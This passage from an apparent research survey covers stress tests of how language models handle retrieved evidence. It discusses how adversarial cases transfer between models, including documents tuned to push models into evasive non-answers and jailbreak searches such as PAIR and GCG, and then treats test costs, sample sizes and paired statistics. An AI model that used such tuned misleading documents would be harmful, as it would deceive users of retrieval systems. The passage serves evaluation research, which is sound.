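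ReEval's cases also have less reason to stop working on other models, because nobody tuned them or kept only those that ChatGPT answered wrongly. Apart from the choice of questions, little about them depends on ChatGPT's particular weaknesses. They are more like an ordinary set of difficult questions, on which most models make errors. Errors on other models are therefore much less surprising for ReEval than for a jailbreak that a program tuned on one model.

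None of these studies tests either explanation directly. Jailbreaks also have to overcome safety training, which differs between companies, so their uneven transfer may have little to do with the form of the attack. A direct test would tune meaningless strings and readable rewrites on one model, using the same documents, questions and number of attempts for both, and then measure how much of its effect each kept on the same set of other models.

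### Misleading documents tuned on another model

Misleading documents come closer to such a test, because they are readable text that a program has tuned against a particular model. In the study of evasive replies by Zhang and colleagues, a language model writes a document suggesting that the sources conflict or that the matter is too uncertain to settle. The source model, on which the attacker tunes the document, answers a question with the document in its prompt. Over several rounds, a program revises the document until the replies are fluent but commit to nothing. Zhang and colleagues then gave the finished documents, unchanged, to other models. The table gives the share of evasive replies:

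| Source model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 97% | 87% | 92% | 67% | 71% | 47% |
| Llama-2-13B | 90% | 100% | 89% | 65% | 73% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 89% | 96% | 65% | 73% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87% | 84% | 81% | 76% | 62% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 81% | 82% | 45% | 94% | 34% |
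| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87% | 87% | 85% | 69% | 74% | 58% |

Documents tuned on Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, produced evasive replies from GPT-4.1 mini in 67% of cases and from Gemini 2.5 Flash in 71%. This is strong evidence that errors transfer from a small model to more capable ones. Still, each of the six models gave the most evasive replies to documents tuned on itself, and for Gemini the difference was at least 20 points.

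The attack's success depended more on the model that answered than on the model used to tune the documents. Documents tuned on Claude worked on Claude in 58% of cases and on Llama-2-7B in 87%. Claude was the most resistant model whichever model the documents were tuned on, including Claude itself.

Comparisons between more closely matched models depend heavily on which model generated the documents. GPT-4.1 mini gave far fewer evasive replies than Gemini when the documents came from Gemini (45% against 94%), but more when they came from GPT-4.1 mini (76% against 62%). With each of the other four sources, GPT-4.1 mini gave fewer, by 4 to 8 points. Rankings therefore seem to transfer better when neither of the models being compared helped to build the cases. A tester who wants to rank models should choose a generator that isn't one of them, or build cases with several generators and report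 each set separately.

The tuning may have contributed less than the basic content of the documents. When Zhang and colleagues used first drafts instead of repeatedly revised documents, the share of evasive replies from Llama-2-7B on multi-step questions fell only from 81% to 73% with one search system and from 85% to 74% with another. Most of the effect therefore came from the general idea that the sources disagree, and there is no obvious reason why that would work on only one model. They did not test the first drafts on other models, which would have shown whether the tuning itself transfers.

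Judging by the figures, each row covers only about 60 to 95 questions, so the 67% for GPT-4.1 mini could plausibly be from 57% to 76%. The questions also differ between rows, because Zhang and colleagues keep only those that a system answers well without the misleading document. They don't report how often each target model would have been evasive on the same questions without that document, so some of the evasive replies may not be due to the attack. GPT-4.1 mini also helped write the documents and graded the replies, although its grades agreed well with those of human readers.

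Evasive replies aren't necessarily grounding failures, since a model that repeats a document's claim has used its evidence. The results show that misleading evidence affects many models in the same way, which matters for retrieval systems, but they don't show that a case where one model ignores its evidence will make another model ignore it too.

### Evidence from 2026 on other kinds of test

No published study appears to have repeated ReEval's comparison of generators on models from 2026. The nearest equivalent, *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026), changes the questions instead of the evidence and uses models from 2024. Eight models wrote questions about 500 SQuAD passages, and two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, answered them. Some questions contained a false premise, for example that the Normans came from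 southern France. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was faithful to the passage.

The eight writers ranked in nearly the same order by how many failures their questions caused in each target model. This is again error transfer, here between two closely related models. Unlike in the study of misleading documents, the questions a model wrote for itself were among the least effective against it. The 8-billion-parameter model failed 2.5% of its own questions, its lowest rate for any writer, and the 70-billion-parameter model failed 2.9% of its own, its third lowest.

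Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, was the strongest question writer, causing failures in 10.3% of cases for the smaller Llama and 13.0% for the larger one. As with Alpaca, these failures may reflect good questions or bad ones. Alotaibi and colleagues don't report how many of each writer's questions were clear and answerable, though one of them informally checked about 100 outputs from each experimental setting.

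Which Llama model looked better also depended on which model wrote the questions. The smaller Llama failed more often on questions from six of the writers, while the larger one failed more often on those from Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2-72B. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance. The grading is also uncertain because judges disagreed widely about the same replies. The 8-billion-parameter model's failure rate ranged from 0.2% to 15.9%, depending on the judge.

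In a smaller test from June 2026, *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) took 15 altered prompts that had caused errors in Llama 3.1 8B and gave them to Llama 3.3 70B. After a preliminary manual review, Khandelwal reports that a "substantial fraction" also worked on the larger model, but gives no rate. The prompts tested reasoning, following instructions and using software tools, not reading a document. Some made contradictory demands, such as a detailed explanation in exactly three sentences, which could cause trouble for any model. Llama 3.3 70B had also been the main writer of the altered prompts, so it may have written many of the 15 it was tested on.

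## What the tests cost

A tester has to probe candidate questions, write the altered passages, check them, run the target models, grade the replies and eventually renew the set of cases. Most of these steps use calls to a language model. Each call consists of a prompt and its reply, and companies charge by the length of both. Probing, writing and checking happen once for each set, while running and grading happen again for every model tested.

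### Counting ReEval's calls

Yu and colleagues don't report what ReEval cost, but their description allows a rough count. The generator model answers each candidate question twice, with and without the passage. A swapped case then takes two calls, and an enriched case takes five: one to pick out the supporting sentence and two for each of its two versions. For Natural Questions, the calls add up as follows:

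| Step | Number | Calls for each | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing candidate questions | 7,189 | 2 | 14,378 |
| Writing swapped cases | 3,539 | 2 | 7,078 |
| Writing enriched cases | 2,211 | 5 | 11,055 |
| **Total** | | | **32,511** |

The tests took about 5.7 calls for each of the 5,750 cases. This is our own estimate, not the study's, and it is a minimum because it leaves out failed calls and discarded cases.

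Probing accounts for 44% of the calls. A tester could make fewer calls by asking each question with the passage first, and asking it closed-book only if the model answers correctly. If ChatGPT answered about 3,539 of the questions correctly with the passage, this would save about 3,650 calls.

Testing another model takes one call for each swapped case and two for each enriched case, for a total of 7,961. Yu and colleagues used two prompts, each with and without worked examples. Running all four versions takes 31,844 calls per model, almost as many as it took to build the set. Grading added no paid calls because Yu and colleagues used string matching and a small, freely available entailment model. Using a judge model would add one call per reply.

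### What the calls cost

Jeripity Venkata, who tested five models with one-sentence evidence, paid about $95 for 8,970 calls and $15 for another 1,000, or roughly 1.1 cents per call overall. The prompts were short, and a program chose the false answers and graded the replies, so the study didn't have to pay for a generator model or a judge. At the same price per call, building ReEval's Natural Questions cases would cost about $360, but this is a rough estimate because ReEval's passages are longer and prices vary between models.

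Other studies report very different construction costs, depending on the kind of case:

- *OKBench* (2025) generates multiple-choice questions about the previous day's news.
- *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) pairs false answers with invented references that support them. These resemble swapped cases, but the researchers made them to train models, not to test them.
- *FinInteract* (2026) builds ambiguous questions from passages in company filings.
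- *Context Is Not Comprehension* (2025) turns calculations into stories of about 10,000 tokens.
- *DRBench Pro* (2026) sets research questions for systems that search for sources and write a report.

| Study | Cases | Cost of model calls | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OKBench* | 2,350 | $4.21 | 0.2 cents |
| *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* | 29,000 | $77.83 | 0.3 cents |
| *FinInteract* | 173 | about $54 | 31 cents |
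| *Context Is Not Comprehension* | 1,000 | about $1,500 | $1.50 |
| *DRBench Pro* | 144 | $1,611 | $11.18 |

The type of case probably affects the cost more than the choice of model does, although the studies used models with different prices. False answers with supporting text are cheap because a model can write them quickly and few are rejected. When GPT-4o checked the invented references in a new chat, more than 95% passed. Only about 11% of the passages tried for FinInteract yielded a usable question. Each rejected passage cost 2 cents, so rejections account for about half of the 31 cents per case.

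For DRBench Pro, 80% of the money went to mapping the facts around each topic and only 1% to writing the questions. The table understates the total spending because the researchers mapped 240 topics but reported the cost of only the 48 they kept. If the others cost as much per topic, the total was about $8,000.

A cheaper generator model lowers these costs, but it saves money only if its cases are sound.

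### The cost of searching for the worst wording

Testers can reuse a finished set of altered passages, but they have to search for worst-case question wordings again for each target model. One such search, PAIR, has another model rewrite the question. Sharma and colleagues limited it to five parallel attempts of ten rounds each, so it could try up to 50 rewordings per question. Each rewording takes one call to write it, one to get the target model's reply and one to each of two judges, which adds up to as many as 200 calls per question, or 20,000 for 100 questions.

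PAIR could need 200,000 calls to test 100 questions on ten target models. Building ReEval's Natural Questions set and running it on ten models with one prompt would take about 112,000 calls and test 5,750 cases. PAIR's search also looks for rarer failures, so the two tests provide different information.

Searches that replace single words try far more candidates. GCG ran for up to 100 steps and tried 64 candidates at each step, for a total of up to 6,400 per question. Having a judge check whether every candidate kept the question's meaning would take up to 640,000 calls for 100 questions. Sharma and colleagues call such checking "computationally intractable" for these methods and use the judge only at the end.

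Cost also restricted the choice of target models, since Sharma and colleagues left out larger reasoning models for lack of computing power.

### How many cases a test needs

A test with too few cases can waste the money spent on it, because chance may explain the result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model's true failure rate is *p* and the test has *n* independent cases, the 95% margin of error is

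$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a failure rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 cases and 3 points with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The margin is narrower when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 10%, it is about 6 points with 100 cases.

The formula overstates precision when cases are related, for example when several questions share a passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. Some questions in ReEval also appear more than once with different passages, so its 3,539 swapped cases provide somewhat less information than the same number of unrelated cases would.

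Asking each question several times also reduces noise, since a model's replies can vary. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, two replies per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. Repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions also adds noise. Doubling the number of questions would cut it by half. But a repeat takes one call, while a new ReEval case takes about 5.7 to build and at least one more to run, so a few repeats can reduce the variance more per call than new cases would.

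Many testers set the model's temperature to 0, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. In an example with true-or-false questions, the score from one reply per question is just as noisy at temperature 0 as at the normal setting, and repeating the questions at temperature 0 doesn't reduce the noise.

### Why paired comparisons need fewer cases

To find out whether an alteration harms a model, a tester can use the same questions before and after it, or one set of questions with original passages and a different set with altered ones. Using the same questions takes fewer cases. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions with both versions of the passage:

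| | Right after the alteration | Wrong after the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 70 | 12 |
| **Wrong before** | 3 | 15 |

The failure rate rises from 18% to 27%. If these rates came from two separate sets of 100 questions, the rise would be weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 13% of the time. With paired questions, the tester can use McNemar's test, which uses only the 15 questions whose result changed, 12 to failure and 3 to success. If the alteration had no effect, each of them would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 3.5% of the time. Two separate sets would need about 240 questions each to match the precision of the paired design.

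The same test works for comparing two prompts or two models. Lai and Huang used it to compare their main prompt with one that gives the passage priority. On 902 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's adoption rate rose by only about two percentage points, but 22 replies changed to the false answer and one changed away from it. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about six times in a million. When they compared the main prompt with the checking prompt, 9 replies changed one way and 10 the other, which is no evidence of a difference.

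The number of cases needed therefore depends on how often the two results differ. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of tests on long videos, gives a formula for the smallest gap that a paired test will detect 80% of the time:

$$\text{smallest detectable gap} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here *d* is the share of questions that only one of the two models (or prompts) gets right, and *n* is the number of questions. ReEval's comparison of generators used 500 cases per set. If only one of GPT-4 and PaLM was right on 20% of ChatGPT's swapped cases, the smallest detectable gap would be 5.6 points, about twice GPT-4's actual lead.

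Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives an example of two models that score 65% and 60% and whose results are moderately correlated (0.3). To detect that gap, a tester would have to write 1,028 questions if both models answer the same ones, or 2,942 if each model gets a separate set of 1,471. Across 40 real pairs of models, the formula for separate sets gave a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the formula for shared questions.

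In the same example, three of the five sample-size tools and formulas that Kotawala tried give 515 questions, half the correct number, if the user applies a common correction for pairing to their output.

Averaging several replies to each question reduces the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to between 1 and 2 on a test of 164 questions, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). Other researchers can make paired comparisons only if a study publishes its results for each question.

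### Human review

The construction costs above mostly exclude people's time, which can cost more than the calls. For ReEval, three workers judged each of 1,500 passages, making 4,500 judgements, not counting validation questions. Yu and colleagues don't report what they paid. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) gives a wage of $25 an hour for the people who labelled RAGTruth, an older dataset of unsupported answers. At that wage and one minute per judgement, ReEval's sample would cost about $1,900. Having three people read all 7,961 altered passages for Natural Questions would cost about $10,000, compared with about $360 for writing them.

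Having people review every case is affordable when the test set is small. *EviScope* (2026) uses 40 questions, each with four versions of the evidence, and two outside annotators read all 160 cases. They agreed with each other on the expected behaviour in 99.4% of cases. But with 40 questions, the margin of error for any one version can be as wide as 15 percentage points. A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between a few well-checked cases and many unreviewed ones.

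### Long answers and several documents

ReEval covers only short answers that depend on a single fact, and FutureBench supplies one passage at a time. Longer answers cost more to test because, as Yu and colleagues point out, the tester may have to change several sentences together. They are also harder to grade. For DRBench Pro, writing the marking criteria alone cost about $2 per case.

Running the target models also becomes expensive. A report cost 21 cents with Qwen Deep Research and $2.13 with o3 Deep Research, compared with about a cent for one of Jeripity Venkata's short answers. At $2.13 per report, running 1,000 cases once would cost over $2,000 before grading.

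### Reusing and renewing a set

While a test set remains useful, testing a new model requires only the calls to run and grade it. Once the cases leak into training data, a model may pass because it has memorized the planted answers. The cheapest remedy is to plant new answers in the same passages. For ReEval's swapped Natural Questions cases, this would take another 7,078 calls and no new probing. Planting new answers wouldn't help with enriched cases, which need questions that models can't answer from memory.

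New questions can also be cheap. OKBench could produce a set every day for $4.21, or about $1,500 a year. But these are ordinary news questions without altered passages, and a test of knowledge conflict also requires checking how each model answers without a passage.

Writing three passages for each of FutureBench's 1,802 newer questions takes about 5,400 calls, at one per passage. Each model then answers every question once without a passage and three times with one, which makes 7,208 replies even with a single prompt. If a judge model grades every reply, the total is 14,416 calls per model, or about 86,000 for the six models in the study. That is about sixteen times as many calls as writing the passages takes.
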